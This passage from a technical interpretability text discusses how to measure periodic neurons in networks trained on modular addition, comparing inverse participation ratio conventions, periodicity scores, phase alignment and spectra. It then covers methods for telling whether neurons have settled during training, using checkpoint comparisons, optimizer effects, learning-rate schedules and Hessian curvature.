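and its weight for b has the same form. When the neuron squares its pre-activation, the result contains two useful terms, u²·cos(2πk₁(a + b)/p) and v²·cos(2πk₂(a + b)/p), which depend only on the sum. But it also contains four cross terms of strength uv, such as

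uv·cos(2π(k₁a + k₂b)/p)

Only neurons with more than one frequency produce cross terms. These terms depend on a and b in different proportions, so they don't help to find a + b. If k₁ has 80% of the power and k₂ has 20%, then u² is 0.8 and uv is 0.4, so each cross term is half as strong as the main useful term, and other neurons have to cancel it.

A single neuron produces waves in 2a, 2b and a − b, which cancel only when many neurons with different shifts are added together. For p = 97 there are 48 distinct frequencies, and Gromov points out that a wider layer repeats these frequencies with other shifts, which improves the cancellation. We should therefore expect several clean neurons per frequency in a wide layer, whereas most features in the sparse feature decoder had exactly one clean neuron.

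### The inverse participation ratio

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) comes from physics, where it describes how concentrated a wave is in space. Gromov applied it to the Fourier transform of a neuron's weights. For one list of weights, the calculation is:

1. Take the Fourier transform of the list. For 97 weights, this gives 97 complex numbers w̃_ν, with ν running from 0 to 96.
2. Square the magnitude of each one to get its power.
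3. Divide by the total power, so that the shares add up to 1.
4. Square the shares and add them up.

In one formula,

IPR = Σ_ν |w̃_ν|⁴ / (Σ_ν |w̃_ν|²)²

If n entries have equal shares and the rest are zero, the IPR is n·(1/n)² = 1/n. Its inverse is therefore a rough count of the entries that have sizable shares.

A pure cosine with 5 cycles has two nonzero entries in this transform, at ν = 5 and ν = 92. At whole-number inputs, a cosine with 92 cycles takes the same values as one with 5, so the transform splits the power equally between them. The IPR is therefore (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2.

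For p = 97, random weights score about 2/97, or 0.02. The score would be 1/97, the minimum, if all 97 entries had the same power, but their powers are uneven, which roughly doubles it. Random lists typically differ from 0.02 by only about 0.003, so a score of 0.05 is already unusual. The random level depends on p, and is about 0.16 for p = 11.

*To Grok or Not to Grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) scores each neuron by averaging the IPRs of its a weights, b weights and outgoing weights. It gives the possible range as 1/p to 1. With an ordinary transform, however, only a list of equal weights can reach 1, because all its power is at frequency zero. A neuron with such a list doesn't respond to its number.

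It is best to subtract the average from each list before calculating the IPR. Every input uses exactly one of the a weights, so adding 0.1 to all of them has the same effect as adding 0.1 to the bias. This constant offset is unrelated to periodicity, but it changes the IPR. A pure wave with 10% of its power in an offset scores 0.415 instead of 0.5. A neuron's effective bias is its stored bias plus the averages of both input lists.

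### One neuron, several scores

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) uses the same formula but gives the exact solution an IPR of 1. This is the result if we count each frequency once and drop its mirror image. We could also split each frequency into a cosine part and a sine part and treat these as separate entries. The score of a pure wave then depends on its shift φ:

IPR = cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ

This score is 1 for a wave that is all cosine or all sine and 1/2 for an equal mixture, and it averages 3/4 over random shifts. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines its transform with separate cosine and sine parts, then combines them into one height and one shift per frequency. The score depends on whether we calculate it before or after combining the parts.

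The normalization also makes a difference. Gromov's formula sums over all 2p inputs. If we transform the a and b weights separately but divide by their combined power, a pure neuron has four equal entries and scores 1/4.

The table gives approximate scores for p = 97 after subtracting the averages. The scores for the cosine and sine parts are averaged over random shifts.

| Convention | Pure wave | Two frequencies, 80% and 20% of the power | Ideal square wave | Random weights |
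|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mirror images (two-sided) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Each frequency once (one-sided) | 1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Cosine and sine parts separate | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Two-sided, both input lists together | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

A score of 0.5 can therefore come from a perfect wave or from a mixture of two frequencies, depending on the convention. The simplest safeguard is to run the same code on an exact cosine and on random numbers, and report both results next to the trained neurons' scores. Gromov similarly plotted the exact solution's average as a line. The trained network's average stayed below it, which he attributes to remaining noise in the weights.

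### Square waves score worse than mixtures

A square wave switches between a high and a low level instead of rising and falling smoothly. Its Fourier transform has a main frequency k and harmonics at 3k, 5k, 7k and so on, with heights of 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7 of the main one. The main frequency has a share of 8/π² of the power, or about 81%, and the m-th harmonic has 1/m² of that. The sum of the squared shares is

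(8/π²)²·(1 + 1/3⁴ + 1/5⁴ + …) = (64/π⁴)·(π⁴/96) = 2/3

A two-sided transform splits each frequency's share of the power in half, so the square wave's two-sided IPR is 1/3. The neuron that mixes two unrelated frequencies has a two-sided IPR of ½·(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.34. The mixture scores slightly higher than the square wave, even though it combines two features and the square wave has a single repeating pattern.

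This case matters because some trained networks have weights close to square waves. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the pairs for p = 97, from 15 random starting points. For most neurons, the input weights were near one of two levels, with values in between only where the wave changed sign.

Swaroop measured the share of a neuron's input weights that lie within 10% of its high or low level. An ideal square wave would score 1, and a cosine would score about 0.30 by direct calculation. The ReLU networks averaged 0.68. Networks with the smooth activation functions GELU, SiLU and tanh averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, much closer to the cosine.

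But the ReLU weights were not perfect square waves. In the widest networks, the harmonics at 3k and 5k had average heights of 0.22 and 0.07, compared with 0.33 and 0.20 for an ideal square wave. Both heights fit a wave with flat tops and sloping sides. The other harmonics that Swaroop measured had heights of 0.04 to 0.06. If every remaining frequency has a height of about 0.05, the two-sided IPR is roughly 0.37. Without this background it would be about 0.45, so most of the shortfall from 0.5 would come from noise rather than the harmonics at 3k and 5k.

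We can distinguish a square wave from a mixture by checking whether the second-highest peak is at three times the main frequency. With p = 97, frequencies above 48 fold back into the range from 1 to 48, so the peaks can look unrelated. For example, a square wave with k = 40 has its third harmonic at 120 − 97 = 23 and its fifth at 200 − 194 = 6, so its spectrum has peaks at 40, 23 and 6. An unrelated second frequency would land on the third harmonic in only about one in 47 cases.

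Square waves may appear because they work better with ReLU. Swaroop built networks from ideal waves with random shifts and tested them without any training. With 64 ReLU neurons, square input waves and cosine output waves gave 44% accuracy, compared with 37% for cosines throughout. With neurons that square their pre-activations, the same mix gave 80%, compared with 96% for cosines throughout. This fits the finding that square waves appeared only in the ReLU networks, but it doesn't prove that training produces them for this reason.

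ReLU alone can't explain the shape, because He and colleagues found almost perfect cosines in a ReLU network. Their network had 512 neurons for p = 23, no biases, and the same input weights for both numbers, and they trained it on all pairs. The two studies differ in too many settings for us to tell which setting determines the shape.

Extra peaks can also be useful to the network. In networks that square their pre-activations, Doshi and colleagues observed smaller secondary peaks in the spectra of periodic neurons when weight decay was strong. They think these peaks help cancel the unwanted terms, as neurons with low IPR do when weight decay is weak, but they left a detailed analysis for later. A drop in IPR could therefore mean that a neuron's wave has become noisier or that the neuron now helps with the cancellation.

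The shape also affects how often a neuron fires. If a neuron's wave is nearly square, the inputs from a and b are both high for a quarter of the pairs and both low for another quarter. They almost cancel for the remaining half, so a tiny bias determines whether the neuron fires. The effective biases of Swaroop's periodic neurons averaged 0.009, compared with a wave height of about 0.45. With a bias that small, an ideal square-wave neuron would fire on three quarters of all pairs if the bias were positive and on a quarter if it were negative, but its strong responses would be the same.

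### The periodicity score

Swaroop used a different measure to separate periodic neurons from the rest:

periodicity = max_k |w̃_k| / mean_k |w̃_k|

Here k runs from 1 to p − 1, so the score excludes the constant offset. It compares the highest peak with the average height of the whole spectrum. Random weights usually score between 2 and 3.

The trained neurons formed two groups, with most scoring above 7.5 and the rest below 5. The division was the same for the a and b weights. Swaroop calls the neurons above 7.5 structured and the others unstructured. Moving the cut-off anywhere between 6 and 9 reclassified at most two neurons per network. When some of the training labels were wrong, more neurons had intermediate scores and the gap disappeared, so the same cut-off was less meaningful.

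Calculated scores for ideal lists with p = 97 help to interpret the numbers.

| Weights | Two-sided IPR | Periodicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Pure wave | 0.50 | 48 |
| Pure wave with 5% of its power in noise | 0.45 | about 20 |
| Two frequencies, 80% and 20% | 0.34 | 32 |
| Two equal frequencies | 0.25 | 24 |
| Ideal square wave | 0.33 | about 16 |
| Six equal frequencies | 0.08 | 8 |
| Random | 0.02 | 2–3 |

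The periodicity score is very sensitive to faint noise because it averages heights rather than powers. A little noise at each of 94 entries adds up to a lot of height but very little power. This probably explains why the GELU and SiLU networks, whose waves are smoother, averaged only about 17. The ReLU networks averaged 14.4, close to the score of an ideal square wave.

The cut-off of 7.5 separates periodic from random weights well, but passing it doesn't show that a neuron has a single frequency. Without noise, even a neuron with six equally strong frequencies would pass, and one with two scores higher than an ideal square wave. Both scores therefore need to be read alongside the spectrum, or at least the share of power at the main frequency and its harmonics.

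Neither score depends on the size of the weights, so a neuron can count as structured even when its weights are close to zero. This happened in Swaroop's networks with squaring neurons, where about 47% of the neurons were dead, with every input weight below 0.0001 in size. On average, 151 neurons per network counted as structured, but only 81 of these had weights of meaningful size. The other 70 had traces of a wave in weights that had almost vanished.

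### How much one frequency explains

In a transformer, attention comes between the input numbers and the neurons, so there is no simple list of weights from each number to each neuron. Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore measured the neurons' activations. They approximated each neuron's output over the input pairs (a, b) with a constant, the cosines and sines of a single frequency for a and b, and products of two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), this approximation explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's output.

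By direct calculation, the approximation explains about 98.6% of the variance of a perfect ReLU neuron, one with pure cosine weights of equal size and no bias. The rest is in higher harmonics created by the ReLU's sharp corner. For a neuron with random weights, the approximation would explain only a few percent of the variance, so a cut-off of 85% is strict.

However, the measure has the same weakness as the IPR for square waves. A neuron whose input weights are ideal square waves would fail the 85% test, because a single frequency explains only about 76% of their variance. The approximation leaves out the harmonics at 3k and above. We could avoid this by including the third and fifth harmonics, but we should then report the results with and without them.

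Explained variance is useful because it includes the bias, the ReLU and everything before the neuron. But it leaves out the outgoing weights, so a neuron can pass even if the next layer uses its output wrongly.

### Do the three lists agree?

An average IPR over a neuron's three lists of weights also doesn't detect a more basic failure, in which the lists have different frequencies. Suppose the a weights have frequency 5, the b weights have frequency 12, and the outgoing weights have frequency 30. Each list is a pure wave, so the neuron has a perfect average of 0.5. But its output contains waves in combinations such as 5a + 12b, and the neuron can't help compute a + b.

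To rule this out, we can compare the highest peaks of the three lists. Swaroop found that they were at the same frequency for 95.94% of all neurons and for 100% of the structured ones. Because the frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48, three random lists would agree only about once in 2,300 cases.

In three of the ReLU networks, an average of 233 of the 256 neurons were structured, while about 95% of all neurons had matching frequencies. Nearly half of the unstructured neurons must therefore have matched as well. The unstructured neurons score low because their peaks are weak, but many are clearly not random.

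Comparing a neuron's lists can reveal matching frequencies even when the pattern in each list is too faint to raise the periodicity score above chance. Swaroop saved each network when it first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs, long before it generalized. At that point no ReLU neuron was structured, and the average periodicity score was 2.57, which is typical of random weights. But the three frequencies already matched in 16% of the neurons.

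It is important to search for peaks only at frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2, because rounding errors in a two-sided transform can determine which of two mirror-image entries is highest. Two lists with the same frequency may then appear to have frequencies 5 and 92. Choosing the mirror image also reverses the sign of the shift, which would spoil the next test.

### Shifts between input and output

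The IPR uses only the heights of the waves, so it contains no information about their shifts. In the exact solution, the shift of the outgoing weights is the sum of the two input shifts. If a neuron misses this target by δ = φ_a + φ_b − φ_out, its useful contribution to answer c is proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p + δ)

At the correct answer, this is cos δ. A neuron supports the correct answer most when δ = 0, gives it no support when δ = π/2, and lowers its score when δ = π, but the neuron's IPR is the same in all three cases.

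Swaroop found that the structured ReLU neurons followed the rule almost exactly. The circular correlation between φ_a + φ_b and φ_out, which accounts for angles repeating after a full turn, was 0.9986. It was above 0.999 for GELU, SiLU and squaring neurons, excluding dead ones.

Tanh was the exception, with a correlation of only 0.05 even though the networks reached 99.6% accuracy. Most tanh neurons either followed the rule or missed it by exactly half a turn. When Swaroop treated the two cases as equivalent, the correlation rose to 0.967. Tanh is an odd function, meaning tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and an odd function of two cosines contains no wave in a + b unless a bias or another term shifts it. These networks must therefore work somewhat differently, but Swaroop left the details to future work. The phase rule tests for one particular solution, so a neuron that fails it may be part of another.

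An experiment by He and colleagues shows the same dependence on the activation function. They trained a network with ReLU, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, which is chance level for p = 23. ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel out across many neurons with different shifts, so the network's answers depend on the |x|/2 terms.

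Their network used the same weights for both inputs, so φ_a and φ_b were equal and the rule became φ_out = 2φ_a. He and colleagues tracked the average of |sin(2φ_a − φ_out)| during training, alongside the IPR. This average is 0 when every neuron follows the rule and about 0.64 for random shifts. However, a neuron that is off by exactly half a turn also contributes 0, even though it works against the correct answer. Using 1 − cos(2φ_a − φ_out) instead would give 0 for an aligned neuron and 2 for a reversed one.

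Sharing the input weights has a side effect that neither the IPR nor the phase rule detects. Each neuron also produces a wave in 2a − c, with a shift of 2φ_a − φ_out. That shift varies between neurons when the two input shifts are independent, so the waves cancel, but sharing the weights makes the input shifts equal, which sets it to zero for every aligned neuron and makes the waves add up. He and colleagues proved that, with squaring neurons, even an ideal set of clean neurons then gives false peaks at 2a and 2b. These peaks are half as high as the one at a + b, so the network still gives the correct answer.

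### Looking beyond the average

A network's average IPR doesn't distinguish many slightly noisy neurons from a mixture of clean and useless ones. Doshi and colleagues plotted histograms of the per-neuron scores for a network with 500 squaring neurons. After grokking, the whole distribution had shifted to higher values. But when they made 35% of the training labels wrong and trained without regularization, the scores formed two separate groups. An average would fall between the groups and describe few of the neurons. Pruning the low-scoring group mainly removed the memorized wrong labels, so the groups differed in function as well as score.

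The histogram doesn't show how much each neuron contributes. In a similar network, adding batch normalization hardly changed the distribution, and many neurons with low IPR remained. But the network fit fewer of the wrong labels, because the normalization layer gave larger multipliers to the neurons with high IPR. In Swaroop's networks, the unstructured neurons had smaller outgoing weights. A plot of each neuron's IPR against the size of its outgoing weights, including any multiplier, would show both how periodic the neuron is and how much it contributes.

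The scores also depend on which layer is measured. Doshi and colleagues trained deeper ReLU networks with batch normalization and found high scores mainly in the weights near the output, with many low scores near the input. Measuring only the input weights would have shown little sign of periodicity in a network that had generalized.

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, used average IPR to compare networks that grokked with networks that generalized without a long delay. Both kinds of network had ReLU neurons, used p = 113 and were trained on 70% of the pairs. They differed only in the size of their initial weights. The average IPR was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the others. The researchers took a value near 1/2 to mean that each neuron mostly uses the sine and cosine of one frequency, and concluded that both kinds of network had learned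 the same features.

That conclusion is plausible, because random weights would score only about 0.02 or 0.03. But the exact numbers are hard to interpret. With a two-sided transform, no list with an average of zero can score above 0.5, so 0.53 is too high. A constant offset could raise the score that far only if it accounted for about 70% of the power. If the researchers treated sines and cosines as separate entries, 0.53 is possible, but purely periodic neurons would then average 0.75, and both kinds of network score well below that.

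The difference between 0.43 and 0.53 is also ambiguous. On the two-sided scale, an average of 0.43 could mean that every neuron scores 0.43, or that 85% of the neurons are perfect, at 0.5, and the other 15% are random, at 0.02.

The same ambiguity affects another result from the study. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained networks with stronger weight decay and small initial weights. These networks lost only 5% of their accuracy when 95% of their weights were removed. The average IPR in these networks was almost ten times lower, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the periodic solution was breaking down. But a few neurons may have remained periodic while many unused ones lowered the average. A histogram of IPR that weights each neuron by the size of its outgoing weights could distinguish between these explanations.

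### What to report

Anyone who reports an IPR should state whether the transform was two-sided, one-sided or split into sines and cosines, and whether the calculation included the constant offset. Because the score for random weights changes with p, they should show that score and the score for an exact wave in the same table or plot as the results. They should also name the weights and layers used for each score and give a separate value for each input and output list, because averaging the three can hide one that isn't periodic.

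A histogram of the neurons' IPRs is more useful than their mean, especially alongside the number of neurons that have almost no weights. It also helps to report how many neurons have matching frequencies and the distribution of δ for those neurons, since the IPR measures neither. For ReLU networks, the share of power at 3k and 5k helps readers recognize square waves. A useful summary might be: "Two-sided IPR with averages removed, p = 97; exact wave 0.50, random 0.02; 230 of 256 neurons between 0.33 and 0.42 in all three lists, with the same frequency in each; 20 between 0.03 and 0.10; 6 with no appreciable weights."

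A high IPR doesn't show that the network has generalized, since Swaroop also found periodic neurons in networks that never did.

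## Telling a settled neuron from one that is still changing

The scores in the last few sections describe a neuron at a single moment. A neuron can respond to one feature, or follow a single wave, and still be changing. To find out whether it has settled, we need to compare several checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. We also need to rule out other reasons why the neuron might not have changed between them.

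### Why a flat loss curve is not enough

The number of monosemantic neurons can keep rising well after the loss has levelled off, which is when researchers often stop training. Jermyn and colleagues saw this in their decoders with feature frequencies proportional to i^(−1.1). They suspected that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which hardly affect the loss.

The arithmetic supports this. Feature i is present in a fraction ε_i of samples, with a strength s between 0 and 1. If the network always outputs zero for it, the average squared error is

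ε_i · ∫₀¹ s² ds = ε_i/3

The 512th feature is 512^1.1 ≈ 955 times rarer than the first, so ignoring it adds only 1/955 as much to the loss. The rarest 100 features make up almost a fifth of the list, but ignoring them adds only about 2% as much loss as ignoring every feature.

Random variation easily hides such small gains. For a decoder with 1,024 neurons trained on batches of 8,192 samples, a rough calculation suggests that the loss of a network that outputs only zeros would vary by about 0.5% from batch to batch, while learning the rarest feature would lower it by at most 0.02%.

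Rare features also take longer to learn, because a neuron can only learn a feature from samples that contain it. The features hardest to detect from the loss are therefore also the last to get clean neurons.

Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because even when all features were equally common, the number of monosemantic neurons in the widest layers kept rising after the loss levelled off. Perhaps some features that already had a clean neuron were gaining a second one, which improves the output only slightly.

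One way to see late learning is to calculate each feature's error separately and divide it by ε_i/3. The result is about 1 for a feature the network ignores and falls as the network learns it, however rare the feature is.

### Comparing a neuron with its earlier self

Neurons keep their places in the layer during a training run, so we can compare neuron 40 at one checkpoint directly with neuron 40 at the next. Five comparisons are useful:

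- The angle between the old and new incoming weights. A rotation changes how strongly the neuron responds to each feature, even if its score stays the same.
- The size of the weights. A neuron can keep its direction and still contribute more or less to the output. The product ‖w‖·‖v‖ measures this better than ‖w‖ alone, because rescaling the neuron doesn't affect it.
- The firing threshold for its strongest feature. The weights and the bias can both change while the threshold stays the same, or the threshold can move while the weights stay still.
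- The score, such as r or the IPR. This shows whether the neuron is becoming cleaner, but it can't register further changes once it reaches its maximum.
- The preferred feature or frequency. A neuron can switch from one feature to another and have the same score before and after.

The table shows five imaginary neurons with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and constant outgoing weights.

| Weights and bias before | Weights and bias after | Angle | Length of weights | Threshold | r | Preferred feature |
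|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), −0.4 | (0, 2), −0.8 | 0° | 1 → 2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 1 → 1 | x₂ → x₂ |
| (0, 1), −0.4 | (0, 1), −0.6 | 0° | 1 → 1 | 0.4 → 0.6 | 1 → 1 | x₂ → x₂ |
| (0, 1), −0.4 | (0.3, 1), −0.4 | 17° | 1 → 1.04 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 1 → 1 | x₂ → x₂ |
| (0.6, 0.8), −0.5 | (0.6, 0.8), −0.6 | 0° | 1 → 1 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.75 → 1 | x₂ → x₂ |
| (0.70, 0.72), −0.71 | (0.72, 0.70), −0.71 | 1.6° | 1 → 1 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1 → 1 | x₂ → x₁ |

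All five neurons changed, but four have a perfect score at both checkpoints. The fifth rotated by less than 2° and now responds to a different feature.

When training uses random batches, even a settled neuron jitters around a fixed point. We can distinguish this jitter from steady drift by comparing checkpoints at different distances. Jitter produces about the same change over 10,000 steps as over 1,000, whereas steady drift produces ten times as much. Rarer features need checkpoints that are further apart. If a feature is present in one sample in 100,000, it appears in only about one in twelve batches of 8,192, so checkpoints a few hundred steps apart are weak evidence of whether the network is still learning it.

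### Changes after accuracy reaches 100%

A network can keep changing long after it reaches 100% accuracy. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained networks with 128 squaring neurons on modular addition with p = 97, from 15 random starting points. Accuracy on unseen pairs reached 95% at about step 12,600 and 100% by step 15,000, and they continued training until step 100,000. The table gives averages for the later part of training. The size of the first-layer weights is the square root of the sum of their squares.

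| Step | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Size of first-layer weights | Median output for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 731 | 0.60 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 937 | 0.72 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 1,059 | 0.73 |

The target for the correct answer was 1, so the outputs could still improve even though every answer was already right. After step 50,000 the outputs barely improved, but the weights grew by another 13%.

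The growth was also uneven. When Mehendale and Chopra split the first-layer weight matrix into its 65 strongest directions and the remaining 63, the strong ones grew by about half and the rest by less than a tenth. The layer's weights were therefore changing relative to each other as well as growing overall. They didn't follow individual neurons, so we don't know which ones rotated.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, largely determined how the weights changed. The networks trained with AdamW, whose step for each weight, leaving out weight decay, is

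step = −η·g/(√q + κ)

Here η is the learning rate, g is a recent average of the weight's gradient, q is a recent average of the squared gradient, and κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Usually √q is much larger than κ, so steps have a similar size whether the gradients are large or small. But by step 20,000 the gradients were so small that √q was below κ for 87% of the weights. For those weights, the step is close to −(η/κ)·g, which is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 10⁻³/10⁻⁸ = 10⁵.

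To check this, Mehendale and Chopra continued three of the networks from step 20,000 to step 100,000 with different settings. The first-layer weights started at a size of 726.

| Effective learning rate | Final size with AdamW | Final size with gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 658 | 662 |
| 10⁴ | 775 | 783 |
| 10⁵ | 1,040 | 833 |
| 10⁶ (approximate for AdamW) | 1,582 | Training diverged |

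Adding momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, raised the result for gradient descent at 10⁵ to 1,093. Apart from the diverging run, every network still gave the correct output for every pair. So the same network could shrink slightly or double in size, depending on an easily overlooked constant. Any claim that a neuron has settled should be reported with the optimizer and its settings.

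Weights can also shrink late in training, as happened in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, once the wave mechanism had formed. That transformer had much stronger weight decay, which may explain the shrinking.

Mehendale and Chopra also compared the first layer's 89 strongest directions at each checkpoint with those at step 100,000. On their scale, identical sets score 1, but random sets score 0.77 because any two sets of 89 directions in 128 dimensions overlap heavily. The networks scored 0.84 at step 12,500, 0.93 at step 20,000 and 0.98 at step 50,000. Most of the final arrangement therefore formed after the networks had learned to generalize. But a comparison with the last checkpoint must end at 1 even if the networks are still changing, so the high scores near the end don't prove that the networks had settled. Comparing each checkpoint with the one before avoids this problem.

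### When the learning rate falls to zero

Many training schedules lower the learning rate to zero, which stops every neuron, finished or not. Jermyn and colleagues used a cosine schedule with a minimum of zero. If training lasts T steps and starts with a learning rate of η₀, the rate at step t of such a schedule is

η(t) = (η₀/2)·(1 + cos(πt/T))

With 10% of the steps left, the learning rate is about 2.4% of its starting value. The last tenth of training contributes less than 0.2% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Checkpoints from this period will look nearly identical even if some neurons have only half learned their features. For the same reason, if the number of monosemantic neurons levels off near the end of training, the learning rate schedule may be the cause.

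Dividing each change by the sum of the learning rates between the two checkpoints helps a little, but both numbers become tiny at the end. It is more reliable to resume training:

1. Load the final network together with the optimizer's saved averages. If they are missing, rebuild them first. Mehendale and Chopra did this with 1,000 extra steps before they measured gradients.
2. Continue at a constant learning rate well below the original maximum. Keep the data, batch size and weight decay as they were at the end of training.
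3. Run this at least twice with different random batches. Real drift should take a neuron in a similar direction each time, but jitter should not.
4. Continue until the rarest feature of interest has appeared many times.
5. Lower the learning rate to zero again, and repeat the five comparisons with the original final network.

If a neuron has the same values after further training, it has probably settled. If it moves the same way in every run, it was probably unfinished. A low learning rate gives clearer evidence because a high one could push the network into a different solution. Silent ReLU neurons need separate treatment because they get no gradient from the loss and would hardly move in any run.

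Jermyn and colleagues report no restart of this kind, so we can't tell how many more clean neurons their decoders with rare features would have gained.

### Plateaus and jumps

The loss can also level off in the middle of training and then drop suddenly. Elhage and colleagues noticed these drops in their toy models and compared them to jumps between energy levels in physics. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) identifies solutions that a small version of these models passes near during training.

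Their main example has six features and two dimensions, and its output is max(0, WᵀWx + b). Each sample contains exactly one feature, with a strength between 0 and 1. Column i of W represents feature i, and we can draw it as an arrow in a plane. It also holds the incoming weights of the output neuron for that feature.

Chen, Lau and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero. In a pentagon, for example, five arrows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions, and the sixth has zero length. In their experiments, the loss often stayed nearly constant for a while and then dropped as the arrows rearranged themselves.

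The table compares the pentagon with the hexagon, which represents all six features. The losses come from the paper, and the other values follow from its loss formula.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0687 | 0.0482 |
| Angle between neighbouring arrows | 72° | 60° |
| Length of each arrow | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Bias of each represented feature | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| Firing threshold | 0.21 | 0.35 |
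| Monosemanticity score r | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Error for each represented feature | 0.0026 | 0.0080 |

While the network stays near the pentagon, the five neurons with arrows pass all the checkpoint comparisons. But if it later moves to the hexagon, all five change direction, length, threshold and score. The error for each of the five features roughly triples, but the total loss still falls because the error for the sixth feature drops from 0.0556 to 0.0080.

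The biases are more negative in the hexagon, where neighbouring arrows are closer together and interfere more. For the ignored feature in the pentagon, a negative bias keeps the output at zero, which adds (1/6)/3 = 0.0556 to the loss. Raising that bias to 1/12, the feature's average strength, lowers the total loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618. Chen, Lau and colleagues proved that both versions of the pentagon are critical points.

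If its bias is clearly negative, the sixth neuron also gets no gradient. Giving the sixth feature a very short arrow doesn't change this, because the feature's signal is too weak to make any output neuron fire. Small steps therefore can't lead from this pentagon to the hexagon. To reach the hexagon, training must either take a larger step that reactivates the sixth neuron or pass near the pentagon without settling there.

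Chen, Lau and colleagues also calculated a measure of complexity called the local learning coefficient. For these two polygons, it is half the number of independent directions in which changing the network's parameters changes the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon with a negative sixth bias and 8.5 for the hexagon. The 1.5 difference comes from the sixth neuron's two weights and bias, which can change without affecting the loss in the pentagon but not in the hexagon. During training, the estimated coefficient rose when the loss dropped.

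### Gradient and curvature

The gradient is zero at a minimum and also at a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. We can distinguish the two by the curvature of the loss.

A network with one linear hidden neuron is enough to show this. Let u be its incoming weight and v its outgoing weight, and suppose the only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1. The loss is

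L = ½(1 − uv)²

The loss has a saddle at u = v = 0 and a minimum wherever uv = 1. We measure its curvature with the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. The Hessian's eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. At a critical point, a negative eigenvalue means that moving the parameters along the corresponding direction can still lower the loss.

The next table follows gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01, starting from u = v = 0.001.

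| Step | Loss | Length of the gradient | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0014 | −1.00 |
| 400 | 0.497 | 0.075 | −0.99 |
| 600 | 0.38 | 0.45 | −0.60 |
| 700 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

A nearly flat loss or a small gradient alone doesn't show that the network is near a minimum. The loss falls by less than 1% over the first 400 steps, and the gradient is smaller at the start than at step 1,000. The smallest eigenvalue does distinguish the saddle from the minimum, since it is −1 near the saddle and close to zero near the minimum.

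An eigenvalue of zero is normal at a minimum. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) analyses a toy network of the same kind and finds one zero and one positive eigenvalue all along its curve of minima. The zero arises because doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Every active ReLU neuron allows the same rescaling, so a network at a minimum has at least one zero eigenvalue for each active neuron. A completely silent decoder neuron adds 577 more, one for each of its weights and one for its bias.

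The decoder has 590,848 weights and biases, so its full Hessian would have about 350 billion entries. But we can calculate a separate 577-by-577 Hessian for each neuron. If one of these has a negative eigenvalue, the full Hessian has one too, and at a critical point this means the network is at a saddle. The network can also be at a saddle when none of the per-neuron Hessians has a negative eigenvalue, because lowering the loss may require changing several neurons together.

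In a decoder, we can only estimate the gradient from samples, and noise makes the estimate look longer than the true gradient. To correct for this, we can estimate the gradient on two independent sets of samples and take the dot product of the two estimates. On average, the noise cancels and the dot product equals the square of the true gradient's length.

With weight decay, the loss gradient of a settled neuron is usually not zero, because its weights stop changing when the optimizer's push from the loss balances the pull of weight decay. In the networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained, the outward push on the weights was about 2.4 times the pull of weight decay at step 20,000 and about 1.1 times at step 100,000, so the weights were close to balance by then but had not quite reached it.

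If the training targets contain errors, a neuron could be closest to its ideal form before it settles. Maleknia and Sato (2026) proved in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* that, for a class of small networks, the ideal weights are almost never a critical point when a fixed training set contains random errors. Training can pass close to these weights and then move away as the network starts to fit the errors. The decoder and standard modular addition don't have this problem, because their targets are exact.

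### Training to a true minimum

For very small networks, we can try to find the minimum itself and see how far each neuron still has to move to reach it. In *MLPGradientFlow*, Brea, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) recommend first using a differential equation solver to follow the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The solver adjusts its own step size to stay accurate. A method that uses curvature, such as Newton's method, then finds the nearby critical point more precisely.

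Even this doesn't always give a clear answer. Brea and colleagues generated targets with one small network and trained another that had at least as many neurons, so a perfect solution was possible. Because computers round numbers, such a solution would have a loss of about 10⁻³² rather than zero. Almost 20% of the runs had not fully converged after 10,000 steps of the solver and up to 300,000 steps of Newton's method.

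Some of these runs had tiny gradients and a smallest eigenvalue close to zero, but they were probably still moving toward a perfect solution. In other runs, another 10,000 Newton steps did not improve the loss, and it remained unclear whether they had reached a minimum. The researchers could suspect that a run had not converged only because they knew the lowest possible loss. For most trained networks we don't know it, so a small gradient and no negative eigenvalues are good evidence that a neuron has settled, but not proof.

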